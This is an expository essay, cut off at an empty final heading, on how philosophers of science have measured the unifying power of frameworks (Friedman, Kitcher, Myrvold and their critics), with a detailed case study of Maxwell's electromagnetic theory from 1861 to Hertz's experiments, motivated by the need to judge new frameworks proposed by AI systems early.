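# Judging the unifying power of new frameworks proposed by AI systems

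## What it means for a framework to unify

A framework is a set of concepts, definitions and ways of reasoning meant for solving many problems rather than a single one. Newtonian mechanics is a framework, and calculating the orbit of Mars is one of its uses. A framework unifies when a few strict patterns of reasoning account for many things that had seemed unrelated. Its unifying power is greater the more it accounts for, the fewer patterns it needs, and the stricter those patterns are.

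AI systems now propose concepts and methods as well as answers to set questions. As with any new framework, most of the applications of a framework proposed by an AI don't exist when it first appears, but people still have to decide whether to spend a year on it, publish it or fund it. They therefore have to make an early judgement about how general it is.

Whether people or machines can judge unifying power well depends on what exactly it is. Philosophers of science developed the most detailed answers while trying to work out what a scientific explanation is. Some of them proposed that explaining things consists in unifying them. That proposal faces serious objections, but the tools they built for it can still be used to measure unifying power, even if explaining and unifying turn out to be different.

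### Counting laws

The modern discussion starts with Michael Friedman's paper *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974). Its example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Before the theory, physicists had to accept as separate facts that gases roughly obey the Boyle–Charles law relating pressure, volume and temperature, that they obey Graham's law on how fast they diffuse, and that they have particular heat capacities. Afterwards, physicists had to accept only that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, which also yield Kepler's laws for the planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies. Friedman concluded that our understanding grows as the number of independent facts we must take as given falls.

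Counting laws is a poor way to measure unification because the count depends on how the laws are written. Joining Galileo's law to the Boyle–Charles law with "and" turns two laws into one sentence, but nobody understands anything better. One law can also be split into two. If a law M implies a law B, then M is logically equivalent to the pair "B" and "if B, then M", and repeating this kind of split produces many more laws.

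Roche and Sober set out Friedman's remedy in detail in *Explanation = unification*. Friedman counted only laws that are independently acceptable. Roughly, one law is acceptable independently of another when there are sufficient grounds for accepting the first that are not also sufficient grounds for accepting the second. The "and" sentence now counts as two laws, since each half has its own evidence. "If B, then M" does not count as a separate law when our only reason to believe it is that M implies it. On the resulting definition, a law X explains a law Y when X implies Y, Y is acceptable independently of X, X does not split into independently acceptable parts, and X has at least two consequences that are acceptable independently of X and of each other.

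In 1976 Philip Kitcher found a counterexample to Friedman's definition. Physicists derive the law for the adiabatic expansion of an ideal gas (expansion with no heat flowing in or out) from the Boyle–Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics. Those two premises have separate evidence, so their conjunction splits, and on Friedman's definition it explains nothing. Roche and Sober think a stricter notion of implication repairs this, but they raise a deeper objection. In their example, two scientific communities accept the same three laws, and L3 implies both L1 and L2. The first community has run experiments on L1 and L2 separately. The second has evidence only for L3 and believes L1 and L2 because they follow from it. On Friedman's definition, L3 explains L1 for the first community but not for the second, although the laws and derivations are identical.

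If merely possible evidence counted, no general law would qualify as a single law. "All F are G" is equivalent to "all F that are H are G" plus "all F that are not H are G", and there could always be evidence for one half but not for the whole.

Friedman's tally depends on the available evidence, which matters when someone judges a framework early. A consequence that nobody has yet tested on its own is not independently acceptable, so it adds nothing to the tally. A framework that implied twenty unsuspected laws would get no credit for any of them on the day it appeared.

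### Kitcher's argument patterns

Kitcher measured unification by counting ways of reasoning instead of laws, first in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) and then at much greater length in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). On this view, people come to understand nature by seeing that the same derivation applies to phenomena that had looked different.

An argument pattern consists of a schematic argument, its filling instructions and its classification. A schematic argument is a sequence of schematic sentences, which are sentences with some of their non-logical words replaced by letters. For example, a sentence about sickle-cell anaemia might become "Organisms homozygous for A develop P" (an organism is homozygous when it carries two copies of the same gene variant). The filling instructions specify what may replace each letter, in this case the name of a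 gene variant for A and the name of a trait for P. The classification specifies which lines are premises, which lines follow from which, and by what rules. A derivation in a textbook is an instance of the pattern if it matches the schematic argument line for line, follows the filling instructions and has the logical structure given in the classification.

Patterns differ in stringency, which is how hard their conditions are to meet. A pattern is useless if its conditions are so loose that every argument fits it, or so strict that the only argument that fits is the pattern itself.

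Let K be everything that scientists accept at some date. Many different sets of derivations lead from some parts of K to others. Each uses certain patterns, and the statements it derives form its conclusion set. For Kitcher, the unifying power of a set of derivations rises with the size of its conclusion set and the stringency of its patterns, and falls with the number of patterns. Patterns can't be used selectively, so anyone who explains the path of Mars with a pattern has to accept what the same pattern yields for Venus. The set of derivations with the most unifying power is the stock of explanations that science has at that date.

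Kitcher did not say how much stringency is worth one extra pattern, and he allowed that for some bodies of belief there might be no fact of the matter. His formal comparisons cover only cases in which one set of patterns does at least as well as its rival on every count and better on one. He also stated a principle, labelled (O) for optimism, that whenever two sets of patterns have different virtues, some further set combines them, but he admitted that he did not know whether it was true. The theory therefore gives only a partial ranking. Two experts could agree on every fact about a framework and still disagree about its unifying power, because one of them gives more weight to stringency.

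The best illustration is Darwin. Why do two groups of organisms share a trait? Kitcher found in Darwin's work a pattern, which he called Homology, that runs roughly like this:

1. Groups G and G* descend from a common ancestral species S.
2. Almost all members of S had the trait P.
3. P stayed stable along the line from S to G.
4. P stayed stable along the line from S to G*.
5. P is heritable.
6. So almost all members of G and almost all members of G* have P.

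When the pattern is filled in with bats, whales and a forelimb with one upper bone and two lower ones, it yields the fact that a wing and a flipper share a skeletal plan. Other fillings yield many other facts of comparative anatomy, which naturalists previously had to record one at a time. The pattern is also strict, because the derivation fails if the trait is not heritable or if the two groups acquired it separately. A biologist then needs a different pattern, such as one for convergence.

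A longer pattern, Simple Selection, uses natural selection to answer questions of the form "why do almost all members of G have P?" It begins with an ancestral population in which some members had P and others had rivals to P. Each variant is assigned a number, its expected contribution to reproductive success in that environment, and P has the highest. The pattern also assumes that the variants are heritable, that no new ones arise and that the environment stays the same. It follows that the share of organisms with P grows in every generation and that, given enough generations, all of them have it.

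Kitcher granted that Darwin left the pattern implicit and never stated it this formally, and that it does not cover all of Darwin's cases. Explaining the eye requires many rounds of selection. Traits that are still improving as they spread require a variant Kitcher called Directional Selection, and traits that spread because they accompany another, favoured trait require Correlated Selection. Each addition yields more conclusions but also increases the number of patterns.

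Several lines of the Simple Selection pattern were bare assumptions when Darwin published the *Origin of Species* in 1859. Later biologists derived the heritability line from the genetic basis of particular traits, and used population genetics to derive how fast a favoured variant spreads. Kitcher calls this explanation extension, in which a premise of the old pattern becomes a conclusion of a deeper one.

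Genetics went through several such rounds. The Mendelian pattern of 1900 covers only traits that depend on one gene with two variants, one of them completely dominant. Over the next decade geneticists widened it to traits that depend on many genes. Between about 1910 and 1920 Thomas Hunt Morgan's school added linkage, the tendency of genes on the same chromosome to be inherited together, and molecular biologists later added the chemistry. Anyone who judged Mendel's pattern by its filling instructions in 1900 would have correctly called it narrow, but the family of patterns later developed from it proved general.

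### Unity on the cheap

A unification is spurious when its apparent unity comes from a pattern so loose that it would fit almost anything. The extreme case is "α; therefore α", where α can be any statement in K, the set of accepted statements. This single pattern derives everything in K. The stringency requirement is supposed to prevent this from counting as unification. Because the pattern excludes nothing, it has almost no unifying power, however many conclusions it yields. The same reply should handle less blatant cases. The most famous suspected example is the cusp model in catastrophe theory.

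*Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) shows that stringency is easy to fake. For any respectable pattern, one can list all its conclusions and write a new pattern, "α; therefore α", whose filling instructions admit only sentences from that list. The new pattern has the same conclusions and is at least as stringent. Doing this for every pattern in science produces a rival system with an equally good score in which every fact explains itself.

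Kitcher noticed the trick in 1981 and added a requirement against it: a unification is spurious if loosening its pattern's filling instructions would let the pattern derive any sentence at all. According to Gijsbers, this wrongly excludes the ordinary logical step from "α" and "if α, then β" to "β", because the conclusion is a bare letter. It also admits "α is bigger than the moon; therefore α is bigger than the moon", which is empty but can't derive every sentence however much one loosens it. Gijsbers prefers the theory of Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert (1994), which counts each observation that a system derives from its basic stock of statements in the system's favor and each hypothesis in that stock against it. Deriving a statement from itself doesn't reduce the basic stock, so it doesn't count in the system's favor.

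Another way to cheat is to join two patterns and call them one. Kitcher's example is a magician who casts a spell on some table salt, which then dissolves in water. All hexed salt does dissolve. With the made-up predicate "either hexed, or unhexed and with the molecular structure of salt", one could present the magician's pattern and the chemist's pattern as a single pattern. Kitcher ruled this out by allowing only projectable predicates, those that let us generalize from observed cases to new ones, and by counting a joined pattern as the number of patterns it contains.

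This works well as long as the language stays fixed, but new frameworks change it. A new concept that groups previously ungrouped things can look exactly like a gerrymander by the standards of the old vocabulary. Kitcher saw this problem and added a proviso that a gain in unity justifies new concepts and beliefs only if existing knowledge contains no strong arguments against them. The proviso seems sensible, but it leaves the hard cases, which are the interesting ones, to someone's judgement.

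Critics have also attacked the link between unifying and explaining. The height of a tower and the angle of the sun explain the length of its shadow. We can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but that deduction doesn't explain the height. Kitcher argued that the backward deduction belongs to a less unified system, because we can account for the sizes of towers, stars and embryos alike by how they originated and what has happened to them since, whereas unlit objects cast no shadows. Barnes, in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* (1992), replied that Kitcher's theory is intrinsically unable to account for such asymmetries, and that unifying power alone does not determine whether an argument explains. Gijsbers makes a similar argument by reversing the pattern about origins, so that it deduces an object's earlier state from its final state and the changes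 it went through. The known fundamental laws work equally well in both directions of time, so with full information the reversed pattern yields as many conclusions as the original, and we cannot choose between them by unifying power.

Barnes's objection is not fatal for someone who only wants to know how much a framework covers, because a framework that reasons backwards can still cover the same facts. Two other cases from Gijsbers are harder to answer. Suppose that all we know about a vanished town comes from a list of its inhabitants, their clubs and whether they were bald, and that every member of the Rotary was bald. If the Rotary was big enough, the pattern "X was in the Rotary; all its members were bald; so X was bald" yields enough conclusions to justify including it. Including it increases unification but explains nothing, so unification is not sufficient for explanation. Gijsbers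 argues that it is not necessary either, and cites Max Planck's light quanta, which explained the spectrum of a glowing black body but undid many connections that physicists had built on the wave theory of light.

The Rotary case is a reason to distrust long lists of conclusions, since such a list may record only a coincidence with many instances. Planck's case shows that the date of a judgment also matters, because a very important idea can make people's beliefs less unified for years before it makes them more unified.

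Kitcher uses the term "obsessive unifier" for someone who imposes unity where the world has none. David Lewis had raised this worry by asking what happens to Kitcher's theory if the world is messy. Kitcher replied that there are no causal truths independent of our search for order, so a basic mechanism is whatever figures in the best unified system. He also replied that, in practice, working scientists would notice when no single pattern truly fitted all the cases.

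Roland (2008), in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, doubts that Kitcher's criteria for unification would rule out irrelevant additions to a theory. In his example, every premise in a science's argument patterns is prefixed with "God willed that", the premise "Whatever God wills obtains" is added, and the conclusions stay the same. The new set has as many patterns as the old one and yields the same conclusions. It is also equally stringent, because any instance of an old pattern can be converted into an instance of the new one and back again. If anything, the new set looks more unified, since all its patterns now share a form. One could object that God is irrelevant to these derivations, but Kitcher can tell which parts of a theory are relevant only by looking at the best patterns, and which patterns are best is the question at issue. Roland's solution is to accept a causal order that exists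 whatever patterns we prefer, and to test the patterns against it. Kitcher had considered that kind of realism and was uneasy with it, because he could not see how we would learn about such an order.

Roland's example is a wrapper, a new vocabulary into which one can translate every known result of some field, but from which nothing new follows. The theology in it is incidental, since people also produce wrappers in earnest. By Kitcher's criteria, the translation unifies exactly as much as the original. A few such translations later turn out to make new results easy to find, but one can't tell which from the list of translated results.

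### Myrvold's measure

Wayne Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003) proposes a numerical measure of unification. The measure is Bayesian, meaning that it treats degrees of belief as probabilities that change with evidence. On this account, a theory unifies two phenomena to the extent that learning about one tells us more about the other if we assume the theory than if we do not.

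For two phenomena p and q, the information that one carries about the other is

I(p, q) = log₂ [ Pr(p and q) / (Pr(p) × Pr(q)) ].

If p and q are independent, the fraction is 1 and the information is zero. Each additional bit stands for a doubling of the fraction. Work out the same quantity on the assumption that the theory h is true, and subtract:

U(p, q; h) = I(p, q | h) − I(p, q).

Suppose each phenomenon has probability 1/8, with or without the theory. Without the theory they are independent, so neither carries any information about the other, and the chance of both is 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. With the theory they always occur together, so the chance of both is 1/8. The fraction is now 1/8 divided by 1/64, which is 8, and the logarithm of 8 to base 2 is 3, so the theory has gained three bits.

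Those bits count as evidence. In the example, neither phenomenon alone favours the theory, since each was as likely without it. Together they do, because the pair was eight times as likely with the theory. By Bayes's theorem, the theory becomes eight times as probable, so one that started at 1 per cent ends at 8. Myrvold showed that in general, on a logarithmic scale, the support two phenomena jointly give a theory is the sum of the support each gives alone, plus U.

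This score needs no separate penalty for looseness. Suppose a framework is so flexible that it accommodates p equally well with or without q. Learning p then tells us nothing about q, even if we assume the framework, and if the two were independent to begin with, the score is zero. Oddly, a theory that makes both phenomena certain also scores zero in that situation, because learning one can't change the probability of the other. Kitcher would have counted deriving both from one pattern as a success. The two accounts measure different things, so a framework can do well on one and poorly on the other.

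Myrvold's measure also fails to rule out trivial unification. A bare postulate that p and q always go together scores the same three bits as a theory that explains why they do. Only a low initial probability counts against the postulate, and the judge has to get that probability from outside the measure.

### The missing list

Both measures start from a list of the phenomena the framework covers, which someone judging a new framework early does not have. Without that list, Kitcher's measure has no fixed set of conclusions, and Myrvold's has no probabilities to compare.

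Suppose the example had ten phenomena instead of two, each with probability 1/8, all independent without the theory but always occurring together under it. Every phenomenon after the first adds three bits, for a total of 27. A judge who knows of only two of them calculates 3 bits, and would also calculate 3 for a theory that links only those two. Both calculations are correct, but the judge can't use them to distinguish a very general theory from a very narrow one. Computer programs that score the mathematical concepts they invent have the same limitation, since they can compute a score only from the examples they have.

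An obvious remedy is to add the phenomena that the framework is expected to cover. But someone has to decide which phenomena those are, and the most likely person is the framework's author.

Newton's *Principia* (1687) shows how the list of phenomena a framework covers can grow while the framework is still being developed. Ducheyne traces the steps in *Newton's Notion and Practice of Unification*. Newton first argued that an inverse-square force, one that falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, holds the planets, our moon and the moons of Jupiter and Saturn in their orbits. He used his third law, that every action has an equal reaction, to extend the force to the sun, and then to every pair of planets. Separately, he swung pendulums loaded with nine different materials, including gold, glass and wheat, and concluded that weight on earth is proportional to mass. He extended that result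 to bodies near other planets and then to all bodies. Finally, he extended the inverse-square law to all bodies too. Ducheyne objects that Newton unified by enlarging the domain, which Kitcher's definitions hold fixed.

Ducheyne also doubts that a single pattern provided the explanations. At the harbour of Batsha, in what is now Vietnam, the water stood still on the day after the moon crossed the equator. Newton supposed that two equal tides reached the harbour by different routes, six hours apart, and cancelled out. This assumption is specific to Batsha, and other harbours need their own. A defender of Kitcher can answer that the pattern stays the same and the filling instructions allow local facts to go into the blanks. But if each difficult harbour may have whatever channels it needs, the pattern becomes easier to satisfy and therefore less stringent. How much less depends on whether anyone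 can check the channels.

### Pursuing a framework and accepting it

In the preface to the *Principia*, Newton wished that the rest of nature's phenomena could be derived from mechanical principles by the same kind of argument. He suspected that they all depended on forces by which the particles of bodies attract or repel one another. In a 1981 passage that Ducheyne quotes, Kitcher held that remarks like this led Newton's successors to look for further force laws modeled on gravitation. They already had a pattern of argument, which was to state the force on a body, state its acceleration, set force equal to mass times acceleration, and solve for the path. But they lacked the force laws needed to apply it to phenomena such as the cohesion of solids.

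They acted before the theory of gravity had fully succeeded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* judges that the most positive view anyone could have substantiated in the first half of the eighteenth century would have stressed the theory's promise more than its achievement. The theory had many unresolved problems. The worst concerned the lunar apogee, the point in the moon's orbit farthest from the earth. Theory and observation disagreed by a factor of two about how fast this point moves around the sky, which undercut the claim that an inverse-square force holds the moon in orbit. Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz also objected that a force acting across empty space, with nothing to transmit it, was an occult power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton* holds that their opposition delayed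 Newton's influence on the continent.

These were respectable reasons not to accept the theory, but much weaker reasons not to work on it. Accepting a framework means believing its claims, which depends on the evidence already in hand. Pursuing one means working on it, and that decision can also depend on how large the gain would be if it succeeded, what resources the attempt would take, and how soon a failure would show. A framework with a one-in-twenty chance of proving general may well deserve a year of somebody's time, even though it does not deserve belief.

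Pursuing Newton's framework solved one problem but made little progress on another. In 1749 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation of the lunar apogee's motion further than anyone had before, which removed the factor-of-two discrepancy with observation. Eighteenth-century attempts to build a theory of matter on Newton's hints about short-range forces between particles achieved little. It is hard to see how a careful reader of Newton's preface in 1700 could have told which effort would succeed.

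Confusing pursuit with acceptance may have done harm in the case of continental drift, which Kitcher discusses. In the 1920s and 1930s, Alfred Wegener and his supporters showed that moving continents would tie together much of geology, the distribution of plants and animals, and the evidence about ancient climates. But geologists had an apparently compelling argument that continents cannot move, and Wegener had no good answer to it, whereas Darwin had taken care to answer the standing objections to evolution, such as the gaps in the fossil record. Under Kitcher's proviso, the geologists were entitled to withhold acceptance. But when Arthur Holmes later proposed a way for continents to move, the profession ignored or rejected that as well, even though an objection strong enough to block acceptance is often a good problem to work on next.

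People who judge a framework's generality early can make two kinds of error. In a miss, they judge the framework narrow or empty, and it later proves general. In a false alarm, they judge it general, and it later proves narrow or empty. Both errors concern how much a framework unifies, not whether it is true. Wegener's opponents could see how much his theory would unify but thought it was false, so their error was not a miss. Dismissing Mendel's work in 1900 as a rule about peas would have been a miss. Those who expected Newtonian force laws between particles to produce a working theory of matter within a few decades raised a false alarm about that part of the programme, but not about the rest.

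False alarms are easier to discover than misses. People tend to notice a false alarm when they try to apply the framework and find that it is of limited use. After a miss they drop the framework, so nobody makes the applications that would have shown the mistake. The misses we know about are the ones where somebody persisted anyway, or where somebody else later arrived at the same idea independently. There are presumably others that historians cannot count.

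## Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, 1861 to 1888

In the 1860s the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell developed a theory of electricity and magnetism that also covered light. There was immediate evidence for the connection to light, because a number obtained from electrical measurements was close to the speed of light. Yet most physicists in continental Europe hesitated to accept the theory until Heinrich Hertz produced electromagnetic waves in his laboratory in 1887 and 1888. Some of them were very good physicists, and they hesitated for different kinds of reasons.

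### Electricity, magnetism and light before Maxwell

In the 1770s and 1780s Charles-Augustin Coulomb showed that electric and magnetic forces both fall off with the square of the distance, but the two seemed unrelated. *'…a paper …I hold to be great guns'* (Longair, 2015) traces how physicists connected them. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current always has a magnetic field around it. In 1831 Michael Faraday wound two coils on an iron ring and found that a current in one produced a current in the other, but only as he switched the first current on or off. This showed that a changing magnetic field produces an electric force.

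By mid-century the German physicist Wilhelm Weber had explained most of this with a single law of force between electric particles. Maxwell, in *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field* (1865), called Weber's theory "wonderfully comprehensive" because it covered static electricity, the attraction between currents, induction and diamagnetism (the weak repulsion of some materials by a magnet). In Weber's theory the particles act on one another directly across empty space, with a force that depends on their distance and relative velocity. Maxwell thought such forces raised serious mechanical difficulties. He preferred Faraday's picture, in which lines of force fill the space between bodies and the action passes through that space.

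Physicists treated light as a separate subject from electricity and magnetism. They explained it as a transverse wave, one that vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, in an invisible medium called the aether. Faraday had found one link between light and magnetism: a magnet can rotate the plane in which light vibrates as it passes through glass. In 1846 he suggested that light might be a disturbance travelling along lines of force, but his audience was sceptical. Maxwell later wrote that Faraday's proposal was the same in substance as his own, except that in 1846 nobody had the data to calculate the speed of the disturbance.

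### The displacement current

Maxwell reached his equations through a mechanical model, which he published in 1861 and 1862. He imagined space full of spinning vortices, whose rotation was magnetism. Between neighbouring vortices he put small idle wheels, like ball bearings, so that all the vortices could turn the same way without rubbing. The wheels were particles of electricity. They could travel through a metal, forming an electric current, but not through an insulator or empty space.

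Maxwell then supposed that an electric force can push the stuck particles slightly out of position, as a load stretches a spring. While the force is changing, the particles move, and this movement of electricity is a current, which physicists call the displacement current.

A condenser, two metal plates with an insulator between them, shows why the displacement current matters. When a condenser discharges, a current flows through the wire that joins the plates, but no electricity crosses the insulator. On the older view the current stops at one plate and starts again at the other, whereas adding the displacement current makes it continuous around the whole circuit.

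Maxwell did not claim that the wheels existed, and he called their connection with the vortices "somewhat awkward". In the 1865 paper he left them out and kept the displacement current as part of a system of twenty equations.

### From the equations to waves

The simplest derivation of the waves is in Maxwell's *On a Method of Making a Direct Comparison of Electrostatic with Electromagnetic Force* (1868). Suppose a disturbance travels along a line z through an insulator. Let β be the magnetic intensity, P the electric force, f the displacement of electricity and p the current. The magnetic and electric forces are at right angles to z and to each other. Four relations connect them:

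1. dβ/dz = −4πp. A current has a magnetic field around it (Ørsted's discovery in mathematical form).
2. dP/dz = −μ dβ/dt. A changing magnetic field produces an electric force (Faraday's induction). The constant μ measures how readily the material magnetizes.
3. P = kf. The displacement is proportional to the force. Maxwell called k the material's electric elasticity.
4. p = df/dt. A changing displacement is a current.

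Eliminating p, P and f leaves

d²β/dt² = (k / 4πμ) d²β/dz²,

which is the equation of a wave with speed V = √(k / 4πμ). A changing magnetic field produces an electric force, the force displaces electricity, and the changing displacement produces a magnetic field a little further along. Without the displacement current, p would be zero in an insulator, β would be the same everywhere along the line, and there would be no wave. The electromagnetic theory of light therefore depended on the one relation that had no direct experimental support.

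The equations allow only transverse waves. Experiments on polarized light had already led physicists to conclude that light is transverse, so the theory matched a known property of light before anyone calculated the waves' speed.

### Two measurements of one speed

To calculate the speed, Maxwell needed k, which he could get from purely electrical experiments. Physicists defined the electrostatic unit of charge by the repulsion between charges at rest and the electromagnetic unit by the force between currents. The number of electrostatic units in one electromagnetic unit has the dimensions of a speed, v. In Maxwell's theory k equals 4πv², and μ is 1 in air, so the waves should travel at speed v.

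Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had published a value for v in 1856. They measured the charge on a condenser electrostatically, then discharged it through a galvanometer to measure the same charge by its magnetic effect. Maxwell remarked that they used light only "to see the instruments". His 1865 paper compared their result with three values for the speed of light.

| Source of the value | Metres per second | Weber and Kohlrausch's value compared with it |
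|---|---|---|
| Weber and Kohlrausch, electrical | 310,740,000 | |
| Fizeau, light in air | 314,858,000 | 1.3% lower |
| Foucault, light in air | 298,000,000 | 4.3% higher |
| Aberration of starlight | 308,000,000 | 0.9% higher |

The measurements supported the conclusion that Maxwell's calculated speed equalled the speed of light to within about 5 per cent. His figure differed from Hippolyte Fizeau's by 1.3 per cent, but no one could have known that the agreement was that close, because Fizeau's value was 5.7 per cent above Léon Foucault's, which Maxwell considered more accurate.

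The agreement was still remarkable. If a physicist had expected v to lie between a tenth of the speed of light and ten times it, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance of its falling within 5 per cent of the speed of light would have been about 1 in 46. That equals about five and a half bits on Myrvold's measure of unification. The range is arbitrary, and a wider one would give a higher figure.

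The next measurement, in 1868, did not improve the agreement. Maxwell balanced the attraction between two charged discs against the repulsion between two coils carrying currents, using a borrowed battery of 2,600 cells. He obtained 288,000,000 metres per second, which was 7.3 per cent below Weber and Kohlrausch's value and 3.4 per cent below Foucault's. He put the probable error at about a sixth of one per cent, far less than either difference. He suspected that Weber and Kohlrausch's condenser had partly recharged itself between readings, inflating their result. His own result depended on the British standard of electrical resistance, which was 8.8 per cent larger than Weber's determination of the same unit. The modern value for the speed of light is 299,792,458 metres per second, so the electrical value of 1856 was 3.7 per cent too high and that of 1868 was 3.9 per cent too low. A sceptic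 in 1868 who accepted Maxwell's stated error could reasonably have concluded that the electrical value and the speed of light were close but different.

Two rival theories, both published in 1867, also matched the speed of light, so the match did not single out Maxwell's theory. Maxwell discusses both in his 1868 paper. Bernhard Riemann changed the equation for electric potential so that the potential spreads at a finite speed, and found that this speed was nearly that of light. Ludvig Lorenz reached the speed of light starting from Weber's theory. Neither theory explicitly used a medium.

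Maxwell argued that both theories led to absurdity. In his example, two oppositely charged bodies are held apart by a rigid rod and move along its length. If each body responds to where the other was a moment ago, the one in front pulls the rear one forward harder than the rear one pulls it back. The pair would speed up forever and could supply unlimited work. He thought only a medium that takes part in the action could prevent this. The argument is ingenious, but it concerns what carries the force. The agreement in speeds was good evidence that light is electrical, but much weaker evidence for Maxwell's account of how electricity works.

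### Doubts before Hertz

The most eminent doubter was William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who had done much of the early mathematical work on which Maxwell built. *Degrees Kelvin* (Lindley, 2004) reports that he refused the Cavendish chair of physics at Cambridge three times. In lectures at Baltimore in 1884, he said that he could understand a thing only if he could make a mechanical model of it, and that he could not make one for the electromagnetic theory. But in the same passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Make a mechanical model*, he added, "I firmly believe in an electromagnetic theory of light". He expected electricity, magnetism and light to turn out to be parts of one system. The words come from a stenographer's notes and may not be exact, and the printed edition of 1904 omits the remark about models.

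If the notes are roughly right, Kelvin's judgment was not a miss, because he thought that a theory of this kind would cover all three subjects. He denied that Maxwell's equations alone amounted to understanding them. His demand for a mechanical model was also a poor guide to which theories would last. He spent years on the theory that atoms are vortices, and experimented with smoke rings to develop it. Physicists abandoned that theory even though it had a mechanical model.

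Henri Poincaré recalled that French physicists felt discomfort and often mistrust when they first met Maxwell's work, and Longair thinks the idle wheels in Maxwell's mechanical model were partly to blame. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Longair quotes, compares the mechanical model to the epicycles of ancient astronomy. Dyson argues more broadly that Maxwell's generation found it hard to treat a field as something basic, with no machinery underneath.

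Maxwell did little to help his theory gain acceptance. In a presidential address to British scientists in 1870, he mentioned it only as "another theory of electricity which I prefer", without saying whose it was. His *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873) was more a record of work in progress than an exposition, and he advised people to read its four parts in parallel. On the Continent, many came to the theory through Hermann von Helmholtz, whose equations resembled Maxwell's in a limiting case but who did not treat electricity as a by-product of the field.

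The lack of direct evidence was a better reason for caution. Maxwell acknowledged in 1868 that he knew of no experiment that had detected the displacement current inside an insulator, and that such an experiment would be very delicate. A physicist could agree that the theory would cover a great deal if true and still wait for the experiment before believing it. None of these objections was that the theory covered too little.

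Some physicists used Maxwell's theory before Hertz's experiments. In the *Treatise*, Maxwell calculated the pressure that radiation exerts. For radiation travelling equally in all directions, the pressure is a third of the energy per unit volume, u. In 1884, three years before Hertz's experiments, Ludwig Boltzmann combined this result with thermodynamics. At a fixed temperature T, the thermodynamic relation between energy, volume and pressure becomes u = (T/3)(du/dT) − u/3, which gives u proportional to the fourth power of T. Josef Stefan had already inferred a fourth-power law from measurements of hot bodies. Applied to heat, Maxwell's theory thus accounted for a law that nobody had known in 1865.

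### Hertz's experiments

Hertz used an induction coil to drive sparks between two large metal spheres and detected the effect at a distance by looking for tiny sparks in the gap of a second apparatus. He calculated the frequency from the electrical properties of the circuit. To find the wavelength, he placed a reflecting sheet some way from the source, so that outgoing and returning waves combined into a standing pattern that he could measure. The speed is the frequency multiplied by the wavelength. For waves of about 1,000 million cycles per second and 30 centimetres in length, typical of these experiments, it is 300 million metres per second.

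Hertz then showed that the waves travel in straight lines, reflect, and can be polarized. To show that they refract, he built a prism of hard pitch that weighed about 600 kilograms. The theory soon became standard on the Continent, some 15 years after the *Treatise*. It had accounted for light since 1862, but it gained general acceptance because an experimenter could make a new kind of wave on a bench.

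### Morrison on unity and explanation

The philosopher Margaret Morrison draws two conclusions from this history. The first is that it is a counterexample to the popular view that unification makes a theory more likely to be true. In *Maxwell's Unification of Electromagnetism and Optics* (Morrison, 2000), she observes that the unification seems to have given physicists little reason to embrace the theory, and that even Maxwell did not cite its unifying power as evidence.

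Maxwell did, however, infer from the agreement in speeds that light and magnetism are "affections of the same substance" in his 1865 paper. His argument rests on one improbable coincidence, not on any general merit of unified theories, so it is consistent with Morrison's observation. But Myrvold's measure counts this kind of evidence, so the case is a weaker counterexample than Morrison suggests.

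Muller (2001), in *Critical Discussion of Unifying Scientific Theories*, asks whether anyone ever thought unification was sufficient for acceptance. Supersymmetric theories of particle physics unify a great deal, but physicists have not accepted them, because there is no independent evidence for them. Muller defends the milder claim that scientists choosing between two theories of the same phenomena prefer the one that unifies, other things being equal. He thinks Maxwell's case cannot count against this claim because Maxwell's theory had no rival of the relevant kind. That is doubtful, since Riemann and Lorenz had both connected electricity with the speed of light by 1867.

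Morrison's second conclusion is that the part of a theory that unifies is often not the part that explains. *Models, Unification, and Simulations* (Falkenburg and Hartmann, 2021) summarizes her view that each unified theory she studied owed its unity largely to a particular mathematical structure. Maxwell's 1865 paper drew on Joseph-Louis Lagrange's general mechanics, which can be used to calculate how the connected parts of a machine move without knowing what connects them. Maxwell treated a current as if it were driving a flywheel, which he did not have to describe. The current then has a kind of momentum, and a change in one circuit pushes on its neighbour, which is induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Unity of Science*, Morrison holds that understanding really comes from causal mechanisms, and Maxwell had no settled mechanism.

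She adds that the theory unified some things more thoroughly than others. It showed that light, which had seemed a separate phenomenon, is an electromagnetic wave. It also described electricity and magnetism with one set of equations, but the electric and magnetic fields remained separate quantities. They were unified only by the work of Albert Einstein in 1905 and Hermann Minkowski in 1908, which showed that how a field divides into electric and magnetic parts depends on the observer's motion.

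Kitcher would disagree about explanation, since he holds that to explain facts is to derive them from the best set of argument patterns. Maxwell's pattern is to specify the constants of each material, the charges and the currents, then solve the field equations for the forces or the waves. With different details filled in, it covers an induction coil, a leaking condenser and a ray of light in a crystal. On Kitcher's account it explains all of them, whether or not there is a mechanical model. Muller traces Morrison's dispute with Friedman to two meanings of "explanation", one unifying and one mechanical, and much the same seems true here.

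Her emphasis on mathematics raises a harder question for Kitcher about where the stringency came from. Lagrange's mechanics alone is a loose pattern, since it fits nearly any system of connected parts whose energy can be written down. If Maxwell had offered nothing else, the unity would have been close to spurious. The stringency came from the specific field equations, and especially from k. Condenser experiments had fixed its value before Maxwell used it for light, so he could not adjust the predicted speed of the waves to match the measured speed of light.

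The theory was also strict enough to fail when Maxwell tried to extend it to gravity, which a looser framework would have absorbed without difficulty. He tried to treat gravity as another action of the medium. Because masses attract each other, whereas like charges repel, the energy of the gravitational field came out negative. He could make it positive only by supposing that undisturbed space everywhere holds an enormous store of energy, which nearby masses reduce. He wrote that he could not understand how a medium could have such properties, and he took the idea no further.

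The equations were a better guide to the theory's reach than the mechanism was. Physicists later gave up the aether and kept the equations. But the mechanism was also useful, because Maxwell arrived at the displacement current by thinking about stuck particles and springs.

### What a judge could have known in 1865

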